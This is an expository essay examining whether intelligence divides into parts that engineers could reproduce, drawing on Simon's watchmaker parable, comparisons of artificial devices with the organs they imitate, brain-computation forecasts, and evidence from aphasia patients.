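# Does intelligence decompose into engineerable parts, and what follows for superintelligence?

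## What is the argument, and what would it mean for intelligence to have parts?

Superintelligence usually means a hypothetical artificial system far more capable than humans across virtually all cognitive tasks. One argument that people could build such a system rests on an analogy between the brain and other organs. The heart pumps and the kidneys filter, and engineers have built pumps and filters that take over some of that work. The brain also works by physical means, weighs about 1.4 kilograms, and has a finite number of cells. If engineers could find out what its parts do and make artificial parts that do the same without the limits of living tissue, they might build a mind that surpasses the human one, just as a crane can lift more than an arm.

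That argument combines several separate claims: that the brain is a finite physical thing, that intelligence comes in parts, that scientists can understand those parts, and that engineers can build them. Evidence for one claim can be poor evidence for the next. Because each step sounds modest, someone who accepts the first may feel they have accepted the rest.

### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system about as capable as a typical human across most cognitive tasks, a stage between today's software and superintelligence. *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, on the website Keep the Future Human, notes that the term has never had a firm definition, and that experts variously argue that AGI is decades away or already here. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, puts the line at the median human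 on most cognitive tasks. It adds that the first system to cross that line will already be superhuman at many of those tasks, because current models are so uneven. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a higher standard, the well-educated adult, and splits it into ten equally weighted cognitive components.

Genewein and colleagues define a superintelligence as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts in virtually every domain people care about. As an example, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time. They limit the experts to 2010 technology because people with unlimited tools could always match a superintelligence by building one and giving it the problem. The definition excludes AlphaGo,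 DeepMind's Go-playing program, and AlphaFold, its program for predicting the shapes of proteins, because each is superhuman in only one domain.

An argument that people can reproduce what the brain does would, if it succeeded, show that they can build something like AGI. It would take a further argument to show that they can build a system that outperforms whole research fields.

### The argument in five steps

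Written out in full, the argument from parts goes as follows.

1. Human intelligence comes from a finite physical organ, the brain.
2. The brain's intelligent work consists of component operations.
3. People can reproduce those operations in machines.
4. The machine versions escape limits that biology places on brains.
5. Artificial minds could therefore far exceed human minds.

This is a reconstruction. It joins up steps that different writers stated separately, some of them seventy years apart and for quite different purposes.

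The earliest is the funding proposal that gave the field of artificial intelligence its name. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and two colleagues (1955) asked for funding for ten men to work for two months. They based the request on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can in principle be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it". This combines steps 2 and 3, since a precise description would provide the understanding needed to build the machine. They thought the main difficulty was their own inability to write programs that made full use of the computers they had, rather than a lack of computing power. They listed self-improvement as a research topic but did not claim that machines would far surpass people.

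Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares come closer to the whole argument. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* warns that superintelligence would be fatal to humanity, and its online supplement addresses objections from readers. One page of the supplement, *Isn’t there something special about humans that mere machines could never emulate?*, covers steps 1 and 2 almost word for word. They write that brains and bodies consist of parts that people can study, and that intelligence also consists of pieces, which they identify as algorithms and individual computations. They then relax step 3 by saying that a machine could do the same kind of work by other means, as IBM's chess computer Deep Blue did when it defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, finding winning moves in a very different way than he did.

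A companion page, *Special Behavior is Built out of Mundane Parts*, argues more briefly that because the brain produces intelligence, intelligence is physically possible, and so engineers can probably build a machine that produces it eventually. It supports this with past examples. Fire, the movements of the stars, the chemistry of life and skill at chess all once seemed deeply mysterious but turned out to have ordinary ingredients. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* notes that Lord Kelvin was still writing in 1903 of a "vital principle" in living things beyond physical and chemical forces. This record is a good reason to expect that intelligence has a physical explanation. It is a weaker reason to expect that engineers can build it, because a list of solved mysteries leaves out the unsolved ones, and because people understand some things on the list, such as stars, without being able to make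 them.

An article by AISafety.info, a site that explains AI risk to newcomers, covers steps 4 and 5. It opens by comparing human bodies with skyscrapers, bulldozers, airplanes and bridges, which are larger, stronger, faster and sturdier. It adds that evolution cannot plan ahead, that humans are merely the first generally intelligent system that worked, and that a computer does not have to fit through a birth canal. None of this depends on dividing intelligence into parts. Engineers designed the bulldozer without copying an arm muscle by muscle, and they didn't need to know how muscles contract. The comparison therefore supports the idea that machines can surpass us on some measure once engineers have found any way of doing the job, but it leaves open how they would find one for thinking.

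Other writers predict superintelligence without mentioning parts. In *The Compendium*, a long argument that AI threatens human extinction, Leahy, Alfour and colleagues say that humanity has no formal theory of intelligence and must therefore rely on observation. They observe that AI systems pass one human benchmark after another, and they expect this to continue until machines can do AI research themselves.

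So there is more than one way to argue for step 5, and only some of them depend on step 2. If intelligence turned out not to have separable parts, the Dartmouth conjecture would be in doubt, but the argument from observed progress would be about as strong as before. Even a complete list of the brain's component operations would not by itself show that anyone could assemble a better set.

### Finite, decomposable, understandable, engineerable

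In this report, a thing is *finite* if it contains a limited amount of matter and carries out a limited number of operations in a given time. It is *decomposable* if it divides into parts whose separate workings, plus the way they fit together, explain what the whole does. It is *understandable* if people can grasp an explanation good enough to predict its behaviour and say why it behaves that way. It is *engineerable* if people can produce it on purpose, whether or not they understand how it works.

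Bread shows that some of these can hold without others. Bakers made leavened bread for thousands of years before anyone knew that yeast was alive, so people could engineer bread long before they understood how it worked. The recipe has parts, but the finished loaf has no corresponding parts, such as a flour region and a yeast region with separate jobs. The same could be true of a trained AI system, whose developers can list every ingredient of its training but can't locate where the system does arithmetic.

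The Sun is the opposite case, because physicists can divide its interior into a core that releases energy and outer layers that carry it away, and can explain how it shines, but nobody can build one. A large company's accounts may be decomposable into clear ledgers and still be too much for any one person to understand as a whole. Last week's winning lottery numbers are finite, but there is nothing in them to understand. *Intelligence Isn’t Ineffable* contrasts these numbers with intelligence, which recurs in every human being and therefore, Yudkowsky and Soares argue, has some regularity behind it for science to find.

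Most of the serious disagreement about the argument is over whether each of these four claims follows from the one before. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith accept the first, writing that human intelligence is a capability of the brain and central nervous system. They deny that anyone can therefore build an equal, because they hold that nobody can model a complex dynamic system of this kind mathematically in a way that would run on a computer. Genewein and colleagues assume the contrary. They rely on what they describe as a widely accepted conjecture, that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical idealisation of a computer, can simulate any physical process that uses finite resources. If the conjecture is right, a computer could in principle simulate a finite brain. But the conjecture doesn't limit how long the simulation may take, and one that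 needed longer than the age of the universe to produce a single thought would be of no use to an engineer.

Understanding intelligence is also distinct from building it. Yudkowsky and Soares say their book's central argument does not require intelligence to be understandable, since developers now grow AI systems through training rather than design them piece by piece. The essay *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* makes the same distinction in its title, and draws on electronic circuits that a researcher evolved by artificial selection instead of designing them. The 1955 proposers had assumed that researchers would describe intelligence before they built it.

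### Abilities, pieces of brain and computational steps

"Intelligence has parts" can mean at least three things, and a reader who mixes them up will think the argument is stronger than it is.

The parts of intelligence may be abilities, such as remembering a list, rotating a shape in the mind or following an argument. The ten components that Hendrycks and colleagues score are parts in this sense, and so are the subtests of an IQ test. The parts may instead be pieces of the brain, such as regions, circuits, cells and the hundreds of trillions of synapses through which cells signal to one another. Or they may be computational steps, the operations that turn an input into an output, whatever physical thing carries them out. Yudkowsky and Soares mean parts of this kind when they write about algorithms and individual computations.

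A pocket calculator has abilities, pieces and computational steps. Its abilities include adding, subtracting and multiplying. Its pieces are keys, a display and a chip with many transistors. Its computational steps include "add these two digits and carry the one". These lists do not match up one to one. The same small adding circuit serves all three abilities, so nobody could cut out addition or multiplication and leave the other intact. A calculator from another maker may have the same abilities but a different chip that goes through different steps.

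Human intelligence shows at least one mismatch of this sort. In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people with brains much like those of the handaxe makers invented agriculture, guns and nuclear reactors, without first evolving a brain region for building reactors. They take this as evidence that intelligence has general principles, and contrast it with the specialised brain of a bee, which can build a hive but not a dam. The observation rules out a separate piece of brain for every task people can do, but it is compatible with a coarser division, in which a few dozen pieces with more general jobs combine differently for handaxes and for reactors.

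What an engineer has to do in step 3 depends on whether the parts are pieces of brain, computational steps or abilities. To reproduce pieces of brain, an engineer would have to copy the tissue or simulate it closely. To reproduce computational steps, they would have to discover the brain's methods. To reproduce abilities, they would only have to match the brain's results, as Deep Blue did in chess without sharing Kasparov's brain tissue or methods. Each task is less demanding than the one before, but the brain also provides less help with it, because the brain's existence proves only that its own pieces and steps work. An engineer who matches abilities by other means has to find those means elsewhere.

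### Functional analysis

Philosophers have a method for breaking abilities down into computational steps. Robert Cummins described it in his 1975 article "Functional Analysis", and Daniel Dennett gave a more colourful version in his book *Brainstorms* (1978). The analyst explains a puzzling ability as the organised exercise of several simpler abilities, then explains each of those in the same way, and continues until the remaining tasks are so simple that a machine can obviously do them.

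A person can multiply 27 by 32, for example, by multiplying 27 by 2 and by 30, then adding the results, 54 and 810, to get 864. Each step requires only multiplying single digits and adding columns. In binary, where the only digits are 0 and 1, adding two digits takes two rules: write 1 if exactly one of the digits is 1, and carry 1 if both are. A few transistors, acting as switches, can carry out either rule. An ability that schoolchildren take years to acquire can therefore be broken down into operations that switches can perform.

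Dennett wanted the method to answer an old complaint about theories of the mind. A theory that explains vision by putting a little person inside the head to watch the incoming pictures explains nothing, because the little person's own vision still needs explaining. Dennett replied that a theory can use little people as long as it replaces each one with a committee of stupider ones, and keeps doing so until the last ones only have to answer yes or no when asked, which a switch can do.

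Cummins thought a functional analysis was worth having when the simpler abilities were much less sophisticated than the one they explain, and different in kind from it, so that their organisation explains much of that ability. By that standard, dividing intelligence into reasoning, creativity and judgment barely starts the analysis, because each is about as puzzling as intelligence itself. A list of ten cognitive components is likewise only the first step of a functional analysis, and the hard steps remain.

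The method is not guaranteed to succeed. It works for multiplication because mathematicians designed the procedure. Nobody has analysed telling a joke or noticing that a friend is upset down to the level of switches, and McCarthy and colleagues were in effect betting that such an analysis exists for every feature of intelligence. Even when an analysis succeeds, the brain may use a different procedure. Adding up thirty-two 27s, for example, also gives 864. And, as Cummins stressed, the simpler abilities may belong to the whole system and not to any component. A person who can multiply 27 by 2 need not contain a part that does so. Functional analysis can thus show that an ability divides into steps a machine could take, without showing whether the brain itself divides into parts.

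### Near-decomposability and the watchmakers

Physical systems can be divided into parts to varying degrees. The standard account of this comes from Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are strong and those between them are weak but not negligible.

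His illustration is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. The rooms inside have good but imperfect insulation between them, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After several hours, the cubicles within each room have evened out, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is at nearly one temperature. Once the cubicles have evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to track the remaining changes.

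The same system can be described by a matrix, a table of numbers in which the entry in row *i* and column *j* is the rate at which heat flows from cubicle *i* to cubicle *j* per degree of temperature difference. If the cubicles are grouped by room, all the large entries fall into square blocks along the diagonal, and every entry outside the blocks is zero or smaller than some small number ε. In any system with a matrix of this form, each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run. In the long run, each part depends on the others only in aggregate, as a room depends on the average temperature next door and not on the temperature of any particular cubicle there.

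Near decomposability lets an engineer study, repair or replace one part while treating the rest of the system as a handful of averages. How many systems qualify depends on how small ε has to be. Simon conceded that nearly decomposable systems are a tiny fraction of all imaginable systems, but he thought they were common in nature. He used a parable about two watchmakers to explain why he expected nature to favour systems built from subsystems.

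Tempus and Hora each make watches of 1,000 pieces, and customers keep telephoning. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls apart and he has to start again. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten pieces, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch. That makes 100 + 10 + 1 = 111 small assemblies, and an interruption destroys only the one he is working on. If the chance of an interruption is 1% for each piece added, Tempus has a 0.99^1000 chance, or about 43 in a million, of finishing a watch without interruption. Hora has to add only ten pieces in a row to finish an assembly, which he manages about nine times out of ten.

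If *p* is the chance of interruption at each piece, the expected number of attempts to add a piece before *n* succeed in a row is ((1 − *p*)^(−*n*) − 1) / *p*. With *p* at 0.01 this gives:

| | Tempus, no subassemblies | Hora, subassemblies of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Assemblies to complete per watch | 1 | 111 |
| Pieces to add without interruption | 1,000 | 10 |
| Chance that one try succeeds | about 0.004% | about 90% |
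| Expected attempts to add a piece, per watch | about 2.3 million | about 1,170 |

If each watchmaker tries to add one piece a second, Hora finishes a watch in twenty minutes and Tempus in 27 days and nights, a ratio close to 2,000. Simon put it at about 4,000 by multiplying three rough ratios: Hora must complete 111 times as many assemblies, Tempus loses 20 times as much work at each interruption, and Tempus needs some 20,000 times as many tries for each assembly he completes. His estimate is about double the exact ratio because it assumes Hora uses five pieces on every try, when most of his tries succeed and use all ten. Simon warned against taking the number seriously, and it is very sensitive to the chance of interruption. If that chance drops from 1% to 0.1%, Hora's advantage shrinks to a factor of about 1.5.

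Simon applied the lesson to problem solving with the example of a safe that has ten dials of 100 settings each. Someone who can only test complete combinations should expect to try fifty billion billion of them. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at the right setting, opening it takes 500 tries on average. He argued that partial successes that one can recognise and keep play the same role in thinking that stable subassemblies play in evolution.

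Simon's watchmaker parable explains why complex things with stable intermediate stages should be common, since the others rarely get finished. It is less useful for deciding whether the finished thing can be separated into parts. Hora can assemble his watch in units, but in the running watch each gear drives the next, and jamming one stops them all. In the evolution of the brain, the stable intermediate stages were whole animals, and an ancestor with a smaller brain is not a detachable component of a modern human. Simon claimed only that some hierarchical systems are nearly decomposable. He acknowledged a difficult case in economics, where household consumption is strongly linked to most other sectors, so the matrix of links between sectors does not divide neatly into blocks.

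In most physical and biological systems, the parts that interact strongly are also close together, so you can identify the parts by looking at where things are. But Simon observed that nerve cells, like telephone wires, allow strong and very specific interactions over long distances. A brain could therefore be nearly decomposable and still have parts that are scattered across it, with boundaries that its anatomy wouldn't suggest.

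## Do engineered devices outperform the organs they imitate?

The comparison between brains and other organs is easiest to test where engineers have already built a substitute. Hospital machines do some of the work of kidneys and hearts, cameras do some of the work of eyes, and solar panels do some of the work of leaves. By most measures of efficiency, these devices do worse than the organs they imitate. If they usually did better, that would be a reason to expect the same of an artificial brain.

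### Devices and organs compared

Around 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, compared several devices with their natural counterparts. Scott Alexander reprinted the table in *Biological Anchors* (2022) on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. For each pair, Christiano estimated how much energy or material the device and the organ need to reach the same level of performance. He also estimated the energy needed to make each one, converting the device's price into energy at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour and counting the calories in the organ's fat and protein.

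| Device | Natural counterpart | Measure | Device's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine | Kidney | Energy used | 1,000 times worse |
| Artificial heart | Heart | Energy used | 10 to 100 times worse |
| Solar panel | Plant | Share of sunlight converted | 10 times better |
| Solar panel | Plant | Time to repay the energy spent making it | 10,000 times worse |
| Chemical energy storage | Liver | Time to repay the energy spent making it | 100 times worse |
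| Camera sensor | Eye | Overall performance for the power used | 1,000 to 10,000 times worse |
| V100, an Nvidia chip from 2017 | Brain | Computation per watt | 10 to 100 times worse |
| V100 | Brain | Energy spent making it | 10,000 times worse |
| Machines that move | Animals | Energy used | 100 times worse |

Christiano concluded that devices are typically two to three orders of magnitude less efficient than organs (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten), and that the cost of making them adds another two to four. These figures are rough, and his table doesn't always match the calculations behind it. His calculation for energy storage, for example, gives a factor of 1,000, but the table lists 100, and he did no full calculation for movement. Alexander observed that the estimates span five orders of magnitude, which makes any "typical" gap hard to rely on.

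In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Filan (2021) asked Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who used the table in a forecast, why engineers do worse than evolution even though only engineers can plan. She answered that a tiny fraction of humanity has worked on cameras for about a century, while evolution had billions of years to develop eyes and everything else. She added that cameras are still improving.

### A kidney and a dialysis machine

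The first row of the table shows how much guesswork goes into these numbers. A dialysis machine draws 2 to 3 kilowatts, and a patient uses one for about ten hours a week, or 6% of the time. Christiano estimated that this averages about 170 watts over the whole week. He had no measurement for the kidneys, so he estimated their power use from their weight. They make up about 0.5% of the body, and 0.5% of the body's roughly 80 watts is 0.4 watts, which he rounded up to 0.5. By these estimates, the machine uses 340 times as much power as the kidneys, which the table rounds to three orders of magnitude.

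The half-watt figure is almost certainly too low, because kidneys work much harder than most tissue. They filter around 180 litres of fluid out of the blood every day and return nearly all of it. Physiologists usually put the kidneys' share of the body's resting energy use at 7 to 10%, or 6 to 8 watts. By that estimate, the machine is only 20 to 30 times worse.

But a dialysis machine does less than healthy kidneys. Ten hours of filtering a week clears much less waste than two kidneys working day and night. The machine also doesn't make the hormone that stimulates the bone marrow to produce red blood cells, so many patients take it as a drug. A fair comparison would have to count these shortfalls against the machine, but nobody knows how much weight to give them.

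Making a dialysis machine takes far more energy than growing a kidney. Christiano assumed that a $15,000 machine can serve 15 patients, so each patient's share is $1,000, or 20,000 kilowatt-hours at 5 cents each. A kidney contains about 225 calories, or roughly a quarter of a kilowatt-hour. The machine therefore takes nearly 100,000 times as much energy per patient, but Christiano reduced this to about 10,000 because he suspected that much of the machine's price has little to do with what it costs to make.

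Artificial hearts come closer to matching the organ they imitate. A heart uses about 2.5 watts, and Christiano thought an artificial one drew much less than 50. Artificial hearts have improved since he wrote. In March 2025, St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney announced that a man had lived for more than 100 days, some of them at home, with a titanium heart made by BiVACOR. Its only moving part is a magnetically suspended rotor, so it has no valves to wear out. Even so, the surgeons used it to keep him alive until they could give him a donor's heart.

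Some of the most striking progress in replacing kidneys has come from modifying an evolved organ instead of designing a new one. In January 2025, surgeons at Massachusetts General Hospital gave a patient a kidney from a gene-edited pig, and it worked for about nine months.

### Why aircraft still beat birds

People who say that aircraft outperform birds are usually thinking of speed and load. AI Impacts (2020), a project that studies the likely course of AI, compared the energy efficiency of two animals and ten flying machines. It used two measures, and they gave opposite winners. Five of the twelve entries show the pattern:

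| | Metres travelled per kilojoule | Kilograms × metres per joule |
|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 350,000 | 0.21 |
| Wandering albatross | 240 | 2.2 |
| Wright Flyer (1903) | 0.13 | 0.042 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.0021 | 0.61 |
| Airbus Zephyr S, a solar-powered drone | 1,490 | 111.7 |

The butterfly does better on the first measure largely because it weighs about half a gram, and moving so little weight takes very little energy. The second measure corrects for weight, and on that measure AI Impacts found that engineered devices did better by about two orders of magnitude.

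That victory depends entirely on the Zephyr, which AI Impacts added in 2022. Before that, when the comparison included nine machines, AI Impacts' *power of evolution* had found that nature had the most energy-efficient flight. The Zephyr's score also can't include all the energy that keeps it in the air. An aircraft in level flight must use at least enough energy to overcome drag, so multiplying the second measure by 9.8, for gravity, gives the lowest ratio of lift to drag that the aircraft could have. This is about 6 for the 747 and 22 for the albatross, both believable. For the Zephyr it is almost 1,100, while the best gliders reach about 70. AI Impacts left out the energy that flyers gain from sunlight and air currents, which probably explains the number. Without the Zephyr, the albatross beats the 747 by a factor of 3.6.

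By these figures, the 747 uses about 114,000 times as much energy per metre as an albatross, but it moves about 30,000 times as much mass at some 900 kilometres an hour, which no bird can do. Cranes and bulldozers outperform muscles in the same way. Engineers can burn fuels that no animal could digest. The Irish Times' *A natural challenge to human designs* points out that they can also build in metal, whereas nature makes its rigid frames from materials such as bone and wood. A crane also doesn't have to grow from a single cell, heal its own wounds or reproduce.

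Animals often still outperform machines relative to their weight. One industrial robot arm weighs about 20 kilograms and lifts 5, while a human arm weighs about 4 kilograms and can lift 20. AISafety.info's comparisons of human bodies with bulldozers and airplanes are therefore good evidence that machines can do more than bodies if people are willing to use more energy and material, but poor evidence that people design better than evolution does.

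### How much the brain computes

For an artificial brain, the equivalent resources would be chips and electricity. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, but how much computation it does with that power is far less certain.

The usual estimate, as Cotra explained it to Filan, is that the brain has about 10^15 synapses, each passing on a signal about once a second. Each signal does work equivalent to between one and ten floating-point operations, or FLOP, the additions and multiplications that computer chips perform. That gives about 10^15 FLOP per second. Neurons may also compute inside their cell bodies, but there are about a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, so each neuron would have to do a great deal of computing to change the total. Joe Carlsmith, who studied the question for the foundation Open Philanthropy, settled on a 10,000-fold range, from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second,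 according to Astral Codex Ten.

Christiano estimated that the V100 chip performs 50 trillion FLOP per second on 300 watts, and the brain 1,000 trillion on 20. By these figures, the brain performs about 300 times as many operations per watt. He reduced this ratio to between 10 and 100 in his table, mainly because the chip moves more data per operation and calculates more precisely than a brain probably needs to.

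Chips have improved a good deal since then. Nvidia's B200, which many AI data centres use in 2026, draws up to 1,000 watts and has a peak rate of about 2,250 trillion FLOP per second at the same precision. If programs achieve 40% of the peak, as Christiano's figure implied for the V100, the B200 delivers 900 trillion. Before any of his corrections, the comparison now looks like this:

| If the brain performs | Against the V100 | Against the B200 |
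|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP per second | Brain 3 times more efficient | Chip about 2 times more efficient |
| 10^15 FLOP per second | Brain 300 times more efficient | Brain about 56 times more efficient |
| 10^17 FLOP per second | Brain 30,000 times more efficient | Brain about 5,600 times more efficient |

The choice of estimate for the brain matters much more than the choice of chip. But devices improve from one decade to the next while organs stay the same, so each row in Christiano's table holds only for its date. His figures put an ordinary processor from 2000 about two million times behind the brain on the middle estimate.

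An efficiency gap of this size is also less of an obstacle for an artificial brain than for an artificial heart. An artificial heart has to fit inside a chest and run on a portable battery, whereas a data centre can be as large as its owners can afford. At Christiano's 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for a machine that used 56 times the brain's 20 watts would cost about 6 cents an hour, and for one that used 5,600 times as much, less than $6 an hour. The chips cost far more than the power, but the price of electricity would hardly deter anyone who knew how to make a B200 think as well as a person.

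### Can biology say when such a machine will arrive?

All of those figures describe hardware and are based on the assumption that someone already has a program that uses it as well as the brain uses its synapses. A long argument began in 2021 over whether hardware comparisons can help predict when such a program will exist.

In 2020, Cotra wrote a report for Open Philanthropy forecasting "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She started from the brain's 10^15 FLOP per second. She divided this by ten because the system would not have to do everything a brain does, then multiplied by about 100 because human designs tend to be worse than evolved ones. The result was a system that does about ten times as much computation per second as the brain. She then estimated how much computation it would take to train one and when somebody could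 afford it. Her median date was 2052.

Yudkowsky, in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), rejected forecasting AGI from the brain's computing power. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec had predicted that human-level AI would arrive around 2010, when supercomputers would match the brain at 10^13 operations per second. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. Yudkowsky argued that the amount of computation a mind needs depends on how much its builders know about making minds, and that the brain shows only how much evolution needed using very different methods. He saw no more reason to match the brain's computation than to match its power use. A brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts.

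He also thought that a mind as good as ours could run on fewer operations than the brain performs. Part of his case was that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than thermodynamics allows at its temperature. This is compatible with Christiano's table, because the brain can be much more efficient than present chips and still be far from the physical limit.

Holden Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy, replied that he would take a forecast based on watts seriously if useful power had predicted how well AI systems perform, and if systems had shown insect-like abilities at around the power an insect uses. He thought computation came much closer to meeting those conditions. Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, added that computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude while the human effort going into AI had grown by only a few, so he expected hardware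 to account for more of the progress.

As evidence, Christiano noted that a team could have won the 1995 computer chess championship on about a fiftieth of the winner's computing budget with modern software, or less than a thousandth with modern hardware. But he conceded that the old programs could not reach modern strength on any realistic amount of hardware. This favours Yudkowsky, because more computing power helps only those who have a method that can use it, and the supercomputers Moravec forecast arrived before the methods did.

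Some of Cotra's defenders read her forecast as a rough latest date. They reason that engineers with equal hardware should match evolution if it found the best possible method, and should get there sooner if it didn't. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher who had raised the chess-style objection herself, noted that this argument holds only if researchers find good methods soon after the hardware becomes available.

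The forecast's method has so far held up better than its date. In February 2026 Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judged that 2052 no longer looked plausible, since most estimates now put AGI between the late 2020s and the 2040s. The main error was that Cotra expected better algorithms to make training about 1.3 times as efficient each year, when the real figure was about 3. Including hardware growth, effective computing power was growing 10.7-fold a year, not 3.6-fold as forecast. Alexander found that Yudkowsky had been right to expect AI sooner than Cotra did, but that the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected had not appeared.

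The comparison with organs contributed little to the error. At 10.7-fold a year, misjudging the gap between brains and machines by an order of magnitude moves the date by only about twelve months, so a more accurate date would also be little evidence for or against Christiano's table. Yudkowsky's complaint about the table still stands: nobody has explained why the gap between a dialysis machine and a kidney should resemble the gap between a computer program and a mind.

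### The organs that engineers did not copy

Another problem with reasoning from kidneys and hearts to minds is that engineers chose to copy organs whose jobs they could separate from everything else in the body. An adult's heart pumps about five litres of blood a minute at rest. An engineer can specify that flow rate, build a pump that meets it and measure how much energy the pump uses.

Christiano noticed that many other organs are hard to compare with engineered devices in this way. He doubted anyone could plausibly replicate the liver, because it does so many things and physiologists understand some of them so poorly. He found it hard even to say what the intestines' function is, and harder to imagine building a small intestine that would work inside a person. He thought the reproductive system was harder still. He also suspected that for many organs, a device a hundred times less efficient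 than the original would be useless as an implant, so nobody invests in making one and the failure never appears in a table of comparisons.

AI Impacts' *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* (2019) proposed a broader comparison, listing more than thirty problems that both evolution and engineers have worked on. The list includes liver function, but most of the other problems, such as jumping, piercing, tensile strength and producing light, can be stated in a few words and often measured with a single number. AI Impacts planned to record how long engineers took to match evolution on each problem and how efficient their first successful designs were, but it had no results when it published the plan.

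This selection affects the argument from parts, because a mind's abilities relate to the whole mind roughly as organs relate to the body. A dialysis machine shows that people can replace a part whose main job is easy to separate, in a patient whose other organs still work. Chess programs showed much the same for one human ability. Neither shows that every part can be separated this way. Someone who expects it because engineers managed the kidney is already assuming that every part of intelligence is like a kidney or a heart, and that none is like the liver, whose jobs are hard to separate.

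## Does the human brain divide into parts with separate jobs?

Engineers could build a dialysis machine because physiologists knew what kidneys do, partly from studying people whose kidneys had failed. Neurologists have studied the brain in a similar way for more than 150 years. When a stroke, tumour or wound destroys part of the brain, the abilities the patient loses are clues to what that part did. Since the 1990s researchers have also used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen as a rough guide to where neurons are active.

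Step 2 of the argument from parts is that the brain's intelligent work consists of component operations. At first sight, the evidence here is mixed. Studies of patients and brain scans suggest that language, at least, has a part of the brain used largely for it alone. But recordings from thousands of neurons show activity related to one simple decision almost everywhere in the brain.

### What an injury can prove

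Suppose a stroke leaves someone unable to do long division but still able to recognise faces. Neurologists call this a single dissociation. The two abilities may depend on different parts of the brain, or division may be harder and suffer first from damage anywhere, as the flash on a phone with a failing battery may stop working while the clock still runs.

A second patient, who can divide but can't recognise faces, makes that explanation much less likely, since division can't be both the harder task and the easier one. Together the two patients form a double dissociation. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* describes the textbook example, in which damage to Broca's area, in the frontal lobe, impairs speaking, and damage to Wernicke's area, further back, impairs understanding of speech.

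*A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* includes a short proof that no single quantity, *p*, can explain such a pair of patients if more of it never makes anyone worse at either ability. The first patient is worse at division than the second, so if both abilities depended only on *p*, the first would have less of it. But the first is better at recognising faces, so the first would also have more of it, which is a contradiction.

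A double dissociation can also arise without separate parts, when two abilities depend on the same two quantities to different degrees. Suppose a person's score is 2*p* + *q* on division and *p* + 2*q* on faces. A patient with *p* = 1 and *q* = 4 scores 6 on division and 9 on faces, while a patient with *p* = 4 and *q* = 1 scores 9 on division and 6 on faces. *Systemic neuropsychology* points out that researchers have found the same pattern in connectionist networks, computer models in which many simple units share the work.

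Anyone who treats every double dissociation as the discovery of a module is already partly assuming that the brain is modular. Jerry Fodor, the philosopher who gave the best-known account of modules, held that a module must work independently of the rest of the mind, and he didn't think general reasoning did.

The inference is safer in some cases than in others. *Anatomical Modularity of Verbal Working Memory?* concerns JB, a woman whose injury impaired her phonological loop, the short-term store people use to repeat a phone number to themselves. The paper argues that this store is a separate subsystem, but leaves open whether the same holds for word meanings or for executive functions such as planning.

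### Patients who lost language

The best evidence that higher thought has a specialised part comes from language. In 2011, Evelina Fedorenko, Michael Behr and Nancy Kanwisher scanned people to see whether the brain's language areas also handle other kinds of thinking. The position of these areas varies from person to person, so averaging scans across people blurs them into neighbouring areas. The researchers therefore located them in each participant by finding where activity was higher for sentences than for strings of made-up words. They then measured activity in the same places during arithmetic, working-memory tasks, tests of cognitive control and music, and found little or no response.

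A scan can show that a region is active during a task, but not that the task depends on it. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* describes two experiments that test separately whether a region is active and whether it is needed. In the first, healthy people in a scanner judged whether the events in sentences and line drawings were plausible. Their language areas responded to both, but less strongly to the drawings. This result alone doesn't show whether people need those areas to make sense of a picture.

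The second experiment tested S.A. and P.R., two people with global aphasia, a severe loss of language. Both had extensive damage to the language areas of the left hemisphere. Neither could name any pictures aloud. In writing, S.A. named 24 of 60 pictures and P.R. named two. They did very badly at matching sentences to pictures, but they judged whether the drawings were plausible almost as well as healthy people their age.

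Rosemary Varley and colleagues reported something similar for arithmetic in 2005. They studied three men with severe aphasia who could not reliably work out who did what to whom in a sentence like "the lion chased the man". The men could still solve subtractions, where the order of the numbers matters, and sums with brackets.

*Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* disputes what such cases show. It reports that people with the most severe aphasia reason badly, and argues that the patients in earlier studies had lost mainly grammar. Those patients could still match single words to pictures, so they may have kept some inner speech. S.A. and P.R. fit this description, because both scored well at matching words to pictures and recognising synonyms. Their results show that a person can understand events without much grammar, but are weaker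 evidence about someone with no words at all.

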